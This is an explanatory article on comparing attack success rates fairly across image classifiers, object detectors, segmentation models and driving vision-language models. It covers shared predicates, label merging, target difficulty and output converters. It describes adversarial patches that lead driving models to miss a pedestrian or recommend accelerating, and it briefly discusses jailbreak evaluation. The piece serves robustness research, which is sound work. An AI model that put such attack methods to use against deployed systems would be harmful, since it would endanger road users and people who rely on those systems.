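# How to compare adversarial robustness fairly between models with different architectures and outputs

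## Why attack success rates from different kinds of model are hard to compare

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The usual illustration, also used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda. An image classifier, which assigns each picture to one category from a fixed list, labels the photograph "panda". After a small, carefully chosen change to the pixels, it gives a different label, although the two pictures look the same to a person. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the term more widely, as a modified input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior". The word "misbehavior" is needed because many models do not classify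 anything.

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving right outputs when an attacker alters its inputs to cause errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists three common reasons for measuring it: people with something to gain will attack deployed systems, engineers want to know how a model behaves in the worst case, and the gap between human and machine performance under attack is a measure of progress. In practice, all three lead to comparisons between models. A carmaker may want to know which of two vision systems is harder to attack. A researcher may want to know whether some feature of the architecture (a model's components, how they connect and what form its output takes) explains the difference in robustness.

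Comparisons of adversarial robustness usually rely on the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked cases that count as failures. ASR works reasonably well for comparing two classifiers, but it can be nearly meaningless for comparing a classifier with a model that answers in sentences, because a different event counts as a "failure" for each.

### The vocabulary of an attack

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", reported that examples made with one neural network often cause errors in another, even one with a different number of layers or different training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) called this generalisation across architectures the most intriguing fact about them. An attacker can therefore optimise the alteration on the model under test, which is a direct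 attack, or optimise it on another model and reuse it, which is a transfer attack. A low success rate for a transfer attack may mean that the target is robust, or only that it differs from the model the attacker used.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows, can access and may change. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker has little or no knowledge of it and may only be able to submit inputs and read outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between the two.

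The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change the input. For image classifiers, it is often a cap on the change to each pixel. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets this cap at 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet photographs. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most eight steps in either direction.

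An adversarial patch has a different kind of budget. The attacker may change one region of the image as much as they like but must leave the rest alone. In the physical world, that region can be a printed sheet or a screen. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed a patch of about one square metre on the advertising panel of a simulated bus shelter. It filled 5 to 7% of the width of the camera's view when the car was ten metres from the crosswalk. There is no rule for converting a patch of that size into an equivalent limit on the change to every pixel, such as eight steps of brightness.

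Once the threat model is set, a classifier can be described by its clean accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right without an attack, and its robust accuracy, the share it gets right under attack. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy formally. For an image *x* with true label *y*, a perturbation *δ* succeeds if it lies within the permitted set Δ and the classifier's top label for *x* + *δ* is not *y*. Robust accuracy is the share of images for which no perturbation in Δ succeeds. Nobody can search the whole of Δ for a model of realistic size, so researchers run the best attacks they have and report the share of images the model still classifies correctly. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a badly chosen attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

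Attack success rate (ASR) can be calculated in more than one way, even for a single model with a single kind of output. In 2021, the leading entry for small images on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58%. The share of images it gets wrong under attack is 33.4% when measured over all images, but 27.8% when measured only over images it got right before the attack. A paper could correctly report either figure as the ASR.

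### One street scene, four kinds of output

The crosswalk scenario from Fernandez and colleagues is a convenient test scene. A car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h, a pedestrian crosses in front of it, and a bus shelter with an advertising panel stands at the roadside. Four models given the same camera image return four different kinds of output. The fourth model is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text.

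| Model | What it returns | What "the attack succeeded" ordinarily means |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | One label for the whole picture, such as "crosswalk" | The top label is wrong |
| Object detector | A list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score | No sufficiently confident "person" box covers the pedestrian |
| Segmentation model | A category for every pixel | Fewer pixels have the right category |
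| Driving VLM | A description of the scene and a recommended action, in words | The text recommends the unsafe action that the attacker chose in advance |

Suppose a patch removes every trace of the pedestrian from the outputs of all four models in each of 100 frames and changes nothing else. The classifier still correctly returns "crosswalk", so its ASR is zero. The detector loses its "person" box, so its ASR is 100%. If the pedestrian fills 2% of the picture, the segmentation model's pixel accuracy falls by two percentage points, and someone has to choose a threshold to turn that into a success rate. The VLM's text no longer mentions a pedestrian, but in 60 of the frames it still recommends braking because of a red light. If the attack succeeds only when the text stops recommending braking, the VLM's ASR is 40%. These numbers are invented, but each follows from an ordinary definition, and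 a reader who saw only the four rates would conclude that the classifier was by far the most robust.

Some definitions of success are also harder for an attacker to meet than others. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, and with a thousand categories there are 999 wrong labels. Fernandez and colleagues count an attack on a crosswalk frame as successful only if the VLM recommends accelerating, so they would count an equally wrong instruction to swerve as a failed attack.

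Even one model's text can be scored in more than one way. The same study also searched the VLMs' scene descriptions for words such as "pedestrian" or "walker". On the attacked crosswalk frames, one of the three models had a failure rate of 68.4% when scored by recommended action and 51.8% when scored by missing keyword. Results also vary with the question put to the model, an input that a classifier doesn't have. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models* (2024) lists the many ways users can phrase the same instruction as one of two difficulties peculiar to driving VLMs.

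### Semantic homogenisation

Semantic homogenisation makes the rates comparable in two steps. The evaluator first gives all the models the same task, such as deciding whether a pedestrian is in the car's path. The evaluator then translates every output, by its meaning, into a common form, here yes or no, and scores only that. A "person" box on the crosswalk becomes "yes", and so do a patch of "person" pixels in the same place and the sentence "someone is crossing ahead". In the invented example, the detector, the segmentation model and the VLM would now all have an ASR of 100%, which is correct because the same thing happened to each. The whole-image classifier would be excluded because its label doesn't show whether a pedestrian is in the car's path.

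The name comes from a March 2026 paper by Fernandez and colleagues, who compared three driving VLMs with different output styles. One writes a free narrative, one mixes conversational text with three-dimensional coordinates, and one lists critical objects before it decides. They chose these three from more than 20 candidates partly because all of them use only camera images and perform the same driving task. Matching the models' inputs and task in this way is the first half of the remedy. For the second half, they added a "semantic homogenization layer", which passes each model's text through a fixed text encoder. The encoder turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding is one of several possible common forms. A yes-or-no answer is another, and is usually easier to check.

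*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a contest whose organisers saw that nobody could tell a strong new attack from a poorly implemented defence, so they ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence. They scored the defences by the number of images they classified correctly. RobustBench made similar comparisons on a standing leaderboard. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compared segmentation networks of different designs and found one significantly more robust than networks with better scores on public benchmarks. In each case the models shared a task and an output form, so their outputs did not need converting. The newer problem is how to compare models fairly when their outputs take different forms.

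The older work also shows that a well-controlled comparison may have to exclude many models. Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers with random components, partly because such a model's decision can vary between runs on the same image, which changes even the definition of robust accuracy. A similar rule would exclude many VLMs, because they often choose their words partly at random.

The term also has unrelated uses. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) uses it for a measure of how similar in meaning a set of messages is. *LLMs for Qualitative and Mixed-Methods Social Network Analysis* (2026) uses it for a fault in which a language model that codes interviews may reduce a tie that its members understand as "protective solidarity" to plain "friendship". That fault is relevant here too, because a translation that reduces both "a pedestrian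 is crossing" and "a pedestrian is waiting on the kerb" to "pedestrian: yes" loses the distinction on which the driving decision depends.

### When two rates are comparable

Two attack success rates (ASRs) in a common form can be put in one table, but the difference between them may not be meaningful. The clearest treatment of this problem comes from research on chatbots. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a language model to comply with requests it is supposed to refuse. The paper starts from the premise that a measured ASR is an estimate of an estimand, the true quantity that the researcher wants to know.

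They explain the distinction with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Saying that the first survival rate is higher describes the patients in the trial. Saying that the treatment would help patients in general is an inference, which needs statistics. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluation, which also depends on side effects and cost. Now suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Everyone alive at three years was also alive at two, so the comparison favors the new treatment regardless of how well it works. A larger trial would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

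Chouldechova and colleagues derive from this two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the estimands. The second is measurement validity, which means that the rates actually measure those estimands.

Carried over to image models, the condition takes a simple form. Let *x* be a scene from the population of interest, *x′* its attacked version and *m* the model. Let *s* be the true criterion of failure, which equals 1 when the output really is a failure. Then

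estimand: α(*m*) = P[ *s*(*m*(*x′*), *x*) = 1 ]

measured rate: ASR(*m*) = (1/*n*) Σ *J*(*m*(*x′ᵢ*), *xᵢ*)

where *J* is whatever decides in practice whether an output counts as a failure, and the sum runs over the *n* scenes in the test. Coherence concerns the first line. Two models need the same *s*, the same population of scenes and comparable attackers. Validity concerns the step from the first line to the second, where a finite set of scenes replaces the population and a fallible *J* replaces *s*.

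It is easy to compare attack success rates (ASRs) that measure different things. One published comparison reported an ASR of 0.89 for a new jailbreaking method and 0.31 for an established one, but the new method had 392 attempts at each request and needed only one success, while the old method had a single attempt. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. The same problem arises with video. If each frame of a ten-frame clip has an independent 10% chance of failing, 10% of frames fail on average, but 65% of clips have at least one failed frame.

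Poorly chosen test cases can make a comparison invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a large jailbreak study, and judged that compliance would clearly break the provider's rules in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. A driving test set has the same defect if some of its pedestrians are walking along the pavement, where "continue at this speed" is a sensible recommendation. The scoring method *J* can also make a comparison invalid if it errs more often on one model's outputs than on another's, because it can then produce a gap where none exists. A comparison can therefore be misleading even when the scenes, attacks and scoring rule are identical, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues insist that a standardised set-up is not enough.

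They also describe comparable estimands as a necessary condition, which seems slightly too strong. If three-year survival on a new treatment were higher than two-year survival on the old one, the new treatment would be better, because the mismatch worked against it. Similarly, if a model fails a lenient test more often than its rival fails a stricter version, the model is weaker, since it would fail the stricter version at least as often. But an evaluator can tell only which model is weaker this way, not by how much, and must know which model the mismatch favors. That is seldom obvious when one model outputs a box and the other a paragraph.

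Chouldechova and colleagues extend their argument about chatbots explicitly only to other evaluations of generative AI, but nothing in the two formulas depends on prompts, so the argument could also apply to image models. The problem of *J* hardly arises with ordinary classifiers, because a label either matches the truth or does not. In *Position*, a paper on how language models have changed adversarial research, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that success was relatively easy to define for an adversarial image: the change is small under some measure and the label is wrong. They contrast this with free text, which has no such test, so researchers have come to rely on another language model as the judge. A VLM that describes a street in sentences also produces free text, so its attacks are just as hard to score, even though the attack is still a change to an image.

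Attacks on image models are still easier to evaluate in two respects. First, a limit on how much the attacker may change the image has a clear purpose, because the correct answer depends on the image. Replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct answer, so it is not an interesting attack. The evaluator can hold this limit constant. Jailbreak prompts have no such natural limit because, as Rando and colleagues point out, harmful content is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. Second, an image model's output can be scored against the facts. In a simulator, for example, the evaluator knows whether a pedestrian is on the crosswalk.

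### The order of work

The condition suggests an order for the comparison. The evaluator first defines the task, because there is no estimand until *s* is fixed. They then convert each model's output into the common form and check the conversion against correct answers, separately for each model. They attack the models only after this check, since otherwise a conversion error is indistinguishable from a successful attack. Next, they decide which cases belong in the denominator and count the successes. Finally, they assess whether the difference is larger than chance would produce and whether architecture caused it.

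Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define ASR ambiguously and omit the code that computes it. They also found that incoherent estimands and invalid measurements usually cannot be corrected later unless someone has logged the experiment in great detail. The existing logs were not enough for their own case study, so they had to run new experiments.

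## Define one task that every model can pass or fail

A fair comparison needs a yes-or-no question that an evaluator can answer from every model's output, such as "is there a person in the picture?" This question is the shared predicate. It determines the failure criterion *s* in the formulas above, because a model fails when its output gives the wrong answer.

To choose the predicate, the evaluator lists what each model's output can show, picks the most detailed question that all of the outputs can answer, and writes down the failures it cannot detect. Suppose the models are a classifier that labels a whole picture "person" or "no person", an object detector, and a vision-language model (VLM).

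| Question | Classifier | Detector | VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a person present? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is a person on the crosswalk? | No | Yes, if the evaluator knows where the crosswalk is | Yes, if the text gives the place |
| How many people are there? | No | Yes | Yes, if the text gives a number |
| What should the car do? | No | No | Yes |

Only the first question suits all three, but it misses errors of location. If an attack moves the detector's "person" box from the crosswalk to the pavement, the answer is still "yes" and the attack counts as failed, although a car relying on that box might not brake. The question also misses an attack that hides one of two people. The evaluator can fix this second problem by using only scenes with one person, but can't test for location errors as long as the classifier is in the comparison. Without the classifier, the evaluator could ask for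 a box around a single person, as in a study of detectors and VLMs described later.

The choice of task can change which model looks more robust. In *One Object, Multiple Lies*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attacked VLMs that perform different tasks depending on the instruction. Each attack tried to make the model mistake one object for another, such as a bicycle for a motorcycle, but the test of success depended on the task. A caption had to mention the false object and omit the real one, while a detection had to put the false label on a box overlapping the real object. On Florence-2, their own attack succeeded 84.9% of the time when the model labelled a given region, 76.5% in captioning, 64.9% when the model had to locate the false object and 56.5% in detection. It succeeded at all four tasks on 47.1% of the images.

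The ranking of two other models changed between tasks under an older attack adapted for the same test. In captioning, the attack succeeded slightly more often against OFA (13.3%) than against UnifiedIO-2 (10.1%). When the models had to locate the false object, it succeeded far more often against UnifiedIO-2 (45.6%) than against OFA (26.2%).

The number of outputs the attacker has to change also matters. Mao, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that, for very small perturbations, a model's vulnerability to an attack on *M* independent outputs at once is proportional to 1/√*M*. The changes that would damage different outputs partly cancel, so an attack on four such outputs does half as much damage to the average output as an attack on one. The benefit shrinks as the outputs become more correlated and vanishes when they are effectively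 the same task. The paper treats each pixel a segmentation model labels as a separate task, so scoring that model on every pixel and a classifier on one label would favour the segmentation model. A shared predicate removes only some of this advantage, because the segmentation model's single answer still depends on many pixels.

### When the models have different labels

Many models use different lists of categories. The simplest remedy is to keep only the labels they share, but this can discard most of the test. A classifier that labels dogs by breed and a detector that labels them all "dog" share no label, though both recognise dogs. *'Part'ly first among equals* (2016) describes the problem of matching the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs, to the 20 of an older collection called PASCAL. Several ImageNet categories can correspond to one PASCAL category,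 and PASCAL's "cow" had no exact counterpart in ImageNet, so the researchers used the most similar-looking category, "ox".

The alternative is to merge narrow labels into broader ones. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues did this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) to compare neural networks with people, who cannot choose among a thousand labels and would normally say "dog" rather than "German shepherd". They chose 16 everyday categories, made up of five kinds of animal (such as dogs), five kinds of vehicle (such as cars) and six household objects (such as chairs). They then found the ImageNet labels for each category using WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. The 16 categories cover 227 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, according to *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), which used the same categories.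 The 2018 study tested distortions such as noise and blur rather than attacks, but the method works equally well for attacks.

A classifier gives a probability for each narrow label, so the evaluator also needs a rule for turning these probabilities into one category. Studies with these 16 categories have used three rules. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) discarded the labels outside the 16 categories and chose the category of the most probable remaining label. Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities in each category and chose the category with the largest sum. The 2021 paper chose the category with the largest average probability.

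The three rules can give different answers. Suppose ten dog breeds have a total probability of 0.60, with none above 0.15, and two kinds of cat have a total of 0.30, with one at 0.20. The sum gives "dog", but the most probable label gives "cat", as does the average (0.15 for cats and 0.06 for dogs). If the picture shows a dog and an attack produced these probabilities, the attack fails under the sum and succeeds under the other two rules.

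Summing favours categories with many labels. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so a model that gave all 1,000 labels the same probability would answer "dog" every time. Averaging removes this bias, and it has a justification in probability theory. A classifier trained on equally common labels starts with a prior probability of 1/1000 for each. If the evaluator wants each of the 16 categories to be equally likely, a label in a category *c* with *n* members should have a prior of 1/(16*n*). Bayes' rule multiplies each label's probability by the ratio of the new prior to the old, which is proportional to 1/*n*, so

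P(*c* | image) ∝ (1/*n*) Σ P(label | image), summed over the *n* labels in *c*.

This is the average, but summing can work well in practice. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019) reports that summing predicted broad categories more accurately than taking the top label, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) used it in an adversarial study. However, a VLM that only writes "spaniel" gives the evaluator nothing to add or average. If the comparison includes such a model, the top-label rule is the only one of the three that the evaluator can apply to every model.

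### How merging changes the attack success rate

Merging labels changes what counts as a successful attack. For example, two hypothetical models might both correctly label the same 100 pictures of Norfolk terriers, a breed similar to Norwich terriers, before the attack.

| After the attack | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures labelled "Norwich terrier" | 45 | 10 |
| Pictures labelled as something other than a dog | 15 | 30 |
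| ASR with the breeds separate | 60% | 40% |
| ASR with both breeds merged into "dog" | 15% | 30% |

Merging the breeds turned 45 successful attacks on model A into failures, so model A went from the less robust model to the more robust one, even though both models and the attack stayed the same.

Attacks often make models confuse similar categories. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) measured how often models labeled attacked pictures of dogs as another breed. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) found that when researchers used attacks made on one model against another, many of the resulting errors were plausible confusions between similar categories. It asks whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as much as misreading a road sign and causing an accident.

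Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, argue that getting a great white shark labelled "tiger shark" should not count as a real success. They used WordNet to build broader labels and repeated their tests of five attack methods in four settings. The attack success rate was lower with the broader labels in 16 of the 20 cases. In one setting, one method's rate fell from 41.5% to 22.8%, while another's barely changed, from 34.4% to 34.9%, so the second method overtook the first. The attack methods generated new images for the second test, so the change in scoring may not explain the whole difference.

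Which labels to merge depends on what the comparison is for. A driving test can reasonably merge "pedestrian" and "cyclist" if the car must brake for both, but it should not merge "pedestrian" and "statue", because the car should respond to them differently. The evaluator should fix the merged labels before seeing any attack results, since the table shows that choosing them later could change which model wins.

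### Choosing a target of equal difficulty

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model give one particular wrong answer. Some wrong answers are easier to reach than others, so a comparison is unfair if one model's target is close in meaning to the correct answer and another's is far from it. Researchers often choose the target at random or use the category to which the attacked model assigns the lowest probability. The second method gives each model its own target for the same picture.

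*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025) proposes choosing targets from a source outside the models under test. A language model, or a model such as CLIP that links text and images, converts each category name into an embedding. For each true category, the evaluator picks the name with the most similar embedding as the easy target and the one with the least similar embedding as the hard target. The evaluator then uses the same fixed table of targets for every model.

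They tried this on three image classifiers with five attacks. With CLIP as the reference, the attacks reached the easy targets 55% of the time on average and the hard ones 39% of the time. The gap depended heavily on the attack. The strongest one reached almost every target, easy or hard. A weaker attack, known as C&W, gave these rates for two of the classifiers:

| Classifier | Easy target | Hard target |
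|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 47% | 9% |
| ResNet50V2 | 26% | 1% |

MobileNetV2 is easier to attack in both columns. But if an evaluator gave MobileNetV2 the hard targets and ResNet50V2 the easy ones, MobileNetV2's rate would be 9% and ResNet50V2's would be 26%, so MobileNetV2 would look more robust.

A fixed table gives every model the same target, but it doesn't guarantee equal difficulty. Two categories can be far apart in meaning but look alike, and *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* gives examples of attacks that moved a classifier's answer between such categories, though it says these cases are not very common. Difficulty also depends on the reference. The easy targets chosen by the language model BERT were harder to reach than CLIP's, at 48% on average. An evaluator could therefore repeat the test with a second reference and see whether the models keep their order. If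 a tested model contains CLIP, a different reference would be safer.

### Two tasks on the same images

The best evidence that a comparison needs a shared task is an experiment that varied the task and kept the images the same. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) blended MNIST images of handwritten digits in equal parts with CIFAR-10 images of objects such as animals and vehicles. Each image in the resulting Fusion dataset shows a digit and an object overlaid. They trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object.

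The researchers used three architectures: ResNet50, the older and smaller LeNet, and a simple network with one hidden layer, which they called FullyConnectedNet. They trained 20 networks for each combination of architecture and task, using the same 20 sets of random starting weights for both tasks. Each task had ten possible answers. They then attacked the networks at nine strengths, from 0 (no attack) to 0.3.

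Their measure of robustness is the average accuracy over that range, divided by the accuracy without an attack:

R = (1 / (*f*(ε₀)(ε₁ − ε₀))) ∫ *f*(ε) dε, from ε₀ to ε₁,

where *f*(ε) is the accuracy at attack strength ε. R is 1 if the attack has no effect and close to 0 if accuracy collapses at once. Dividing by *f*(ε₀), here the unattacked accuracy, stops a model from scoring higher merely because it was more accurate to begin with.

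| Architecture, fully trained | R on the digit task | R on the object task |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.296 | 0.084 |
| FullyConnectedNet | 0.150 | 0.023 |

LeNet was also more robust on digits after its first pass through the training data. The task affects robustness enough to reverse a comparison of architectures. ResNet50 is more robust than FullyConnectedNet on both tasks, but FullyConnectedNet scores 0.150 on digits, while ResNet50 scores 0.084 on objects. An evaluator who compared those two scores would wrongly conclude that FullyConnectedNet is the more robust architecture.

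The experiment used only the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that Kunhardt and colleagues acknowledge is not strong. A stronger attack might widen the gap or close it. The images are also only 32 by 32 pixels, so the numbers themselves would not carry over to street scenes.

### Equal inputs

The models should also receive the same information. Mao and colleagues used the same image size for all the models they compared, because the number of input values affects robustness. If two models need different sizes, the evaluator can at least start from the same camera image and report how each model resizes it.

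Models with different sensors are also hard to compare fairly. A printed patch may fool a camera but have little effect on a laser scanner, so a model that uses both has information that a camera-only model lacks. That may be a good reason to buy the model with both sensors, but it doesn't show that it processes images more robustly. Fernandez and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing only camera-based driving models.

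A VLM also needs a prompt, and all the VLMs in a comparison should get the same question, about exactly what the predicate tests. "Describe the scene" is a poor prompt for "is a person present?", because a model may detect a person but leave them out of a short description. If a model works properly only with its own prompt format, the evaluator can keep that format and change only the question.

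Strict equality is not always possible. Geirhos and colleagues compared networks, which processed each image in a single forward pass, with people, whose brains can use feedback to process an image again. To limit this feedback as much as they could, the researchers showed people each image for only 200 milliseconds and followed it with a pattern of noise.

### Chance level and a minimum standard

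A model that guesses is right more often when there are fewer possible answers. An attack that reduces a model to guessing leaves it with 6.25% accuracy on the 16 categories of Geirhos and colleagues, but 50% on a yes-or-no question with equal numbers of each answer. Kunhardt and colleagues warn that their measure R would mislead for this reason if one task had two possible answers and the other had ten.

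A shared predicate gives every model the same set of answers, but a poor choice of test scenes can still hide failures. If every scene contains a pedestrian, a model that always answers "yes" will never fail, and its ASR will be zero. Geirhos and colleagues saw similar behavior when they added strong noise to their images. ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time, whatever the image showed. On a test containing only bottles, it would have looked almost immune to noise.

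The remedy is to include scenes without a person and report both kinds of error. Kunhardt and colleagues suggest *d′*, a measure from signal detection theory, for tasks with different chance levels, and it is useful here too. For a yes-or-no question,

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of "yes" answers when a person is present, the false alarm rate is the share when nobody is, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A model with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a *d′* of 2.56. If an attack changes these to 70% and 40%, *d′* falls to 0.78. A model that says "yes" equally often in both kinds of scene has a *d′* of zero, however high its hit rate.

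Models that do badly without an attack should be left out of the comparison, because lucky guesses inflate their ASR. For example, a model that can solve 20 of 100 scenes and guesses in the other 80, with a 50% chance of being right, gets about 60 right, 40 of them by luck. If any small change to the image makes it guess again, about 20 of those 40 will now be wrong. Its ASR, measured over the 60 scenes it first got right, is then about 33%, even though the change did not affect its answers in the scenes it can solve. A model that can solve 80 scenes and guesses in 20 would have an ASR of about 6% for the same reason.

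There seems to be no standard minimum accuracy for models. The closest precedent is in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, which left out distortions so severe that people scored below 20%, about three times the chance level, because comparing patterns of error is futile when people are only guessing. For a yes-or-no task, the minimum has to be much higher. An evaluator might require 90% accuracy on unattacked scenes, with separate minimums for scenes with and without a person. The evaluator should set these figures before the attacks begin and name any model that misses them.

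In a test by Hu and colleagues with computer-generated 3D objects, the classifier recognised only 21.5% of the unattacked versions. The reported ASR of 92.2% therefore describes only about a fifth of the objects.

### The case against a shared task

A shared task may test a model on something it was not built to do. A driving VLM is trained to recommend actions, so its makers could fairly object to a ranking based on whether it can detect a person. In the Fusion experiment, the same architecture was several times more robust on one task than on the other, so a low ASR for "person present" can't show that the model's driving advice is equally robust. An attack designed for one task may also fail to transfer to another. When Zhao and colleagues used an attack designed to corrupt Florence-2's captions, it succeeded on 93.5% of captions but only 24.1% of detections.

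This is a good reason to limit the conclusion, but not to compare each model on its own task. FullyConnectedNet was tested on digits and ResNet50 on objects, the tasks they had learned, and comparing them gave the wrong answer about the architectures. The evaluator can use only the shared task to rank the models, and also report each model's ASR on its usual task to describe that model.

The objection is also weaker if the predicate is part of each model's ordinary work. A driving model has to register a person in the car's path to give safe advice, whatever form the advice takes. The evaluator should read the answer from the model's usual output where possible and avoid retraining the model to produce it. The 2021 paper rejected retraining the last layer of its classifiers because the choices involved could bias the results, and in one small network that layer held more than half of the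 model's parameters. If some models can't reliably answer the only question they all share, even when they aren't under attack, the evaluator should drop those models or report the results separately, without a ranking.

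## Translate each model's output into a common form

After choosing a shared predicate, the evaluator needs a converter to turn each model's output into an answer to it. The converter may be code, a restriction on how the model can answer, a measure of similarity between texts, or a judge. A detector's boxes and a driving VLM's paragraph usually need different converters. That is acceptable if both converters answer the same question and the evaluator measures how often each converter is wrong on each model's outputs.

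The choice of converter can change a comparison by more than the gap the evaluator is trying to measure. In the crosswalk test by Fernandez and colleagues, the highest and lowest ASRs of the three driving VLMs were 4.7 percentage points apart. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) scored the same written answers under two matching rules, with no attack involved. The more lenient rule raised one VLM's accuracy by 9.3 points and another's by 0.2.

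### Parsing the output into fixed fields

A parser is code that reads an output and fills in a fixed set of fields, known as a schema. For the crosswalk scene, the schema could have a single field, "person on crosswalk", with the values yes, no and unusable. For a detector, the parser looks for a "person" box on the crosswalk with a high enough confidence score. For a segmentation model, it counts the "person" pixels in the same area and compares the total with a minimum. If a VLM lists the critical objects under a separate heading, the parser reads that list.

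A parser needs outputs with a predictable layout, and the evaluator has to set the confidence threshold, the minimum number of pixels and the accepted synonyms before the test. Kisel and colleagues, for example, treated "notebook computer" and "laptop" as the same answer. The parser discards everything outside its fields, including the model's confidence, so with a threshold of 0.5, a detector whose score for the pedestrian falls from 0.95 to 0.55 under attack still gives "yes". A parser's great advantage is that it always gives the same answer for the same output, so anyone can check its results.

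Parsers fail when a model doesn't follow the expected layout, and some models depart from it far more often than others. Kisel and colleagues gave four VLMs the names of all 1,000 ImageNet categories and told them to answer with one. InternVL3.5 gave an answer that was not on the list for 0.9% of images, GPT-4o for 5.3%, Qwen3-VL for 10.5% and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%.

The evaluator therefore needs a rule for malformed output, and the rule can decide which model looks more robust. Suppose two models give these answers in 100 attacked scenes (the numbers are invented):

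| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong answer | 30 | 40 |
| Unusable answer | 20 | 0 |
| ASR if unusable answers count as failures | 50% | 40% |
| ASR if the evaluator leaves them out | 37.5% | 40% |
| ASR if only wrong answers count, out of all 100 | 30% | 40% |

The right rule depends on the failure criterion. An unusable answer counts as a failure if the model fails whenever it doesn't give the right answer, but not if the attacker needs one particular wrong answer, such as "accelerate". Leaving unusable answers out is the hardest choice to defend, because the attack may have caused them. All four VLMs gave answers outside the list more often on images that showed none of the 1,000 categories, with GPT-4o's rate rising to 16.4% and LLaVA-OneVision's to 42.5%. An attack that makes a picture hard to interpret might have the same effect. Whatever the rule,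 the evaluator should report the number of unusable answers for each model, with and without the attack.

### Why keyword matching miscounts

Keyword matching is a crude parser for free text. The pedestrian search by Fernandez and colleagues used four words, "pedestrian", "person", "walker" and "crossing", and they describe no exception for negated sentences. Here is how a plain search for those words would score some invented descriptions:

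| Description | Keyword search | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "A pedestrian is crossing ahead." | Detected | Detected |
| "No pedestrian ahead." | Detected | Not detected |
| "The crossing is empty." | Detected | Not detected |
| "The advert shows a person with a phone." | Detected | Not detected |
| "A child is running into the road." | Not detected | Detected |

The second row shows the most serious error for an attack study. If a patch hides the pedestrian and the VLM outputs "no pedestrian ahead", the attack has worked, but the search counts a detection. Another VLM under the same attack might output "the road ahead is clear", which the search would correctly count as a missed pedestrian. The first model would look more robust only because its output contains the word "pedestrian".

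An evaluator can add rules for "no" and "not", for "free of pedestrians", and for "I would expect a pedestrian here but cannot see one", but there will always be more exceptions. If the evaluator controls the prompt, asking the model a direct question is simpler.

### Restricting the answer in advance

An evaluator can avoid most parsing problems by asking the VLM to answer yes or no, choose from lettered options or use a fixed format. This method works only if the evaluator controls the prompt and the model follows instructions. It discards the model's reasons and any answer the evaluator didn't offer, so the options should include "cannot tell".

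A stricter version lets the model produce only words from the list. Kisel and colleagues note that one such method takes 1,000 times as long as ordinary generation when there are 1,000 categories. A yes-or-no question has only two candidates, so it takes little extra time. But the evaluator needs access to the model's word probabilities or its text generation, which many commercial systems don't provide.

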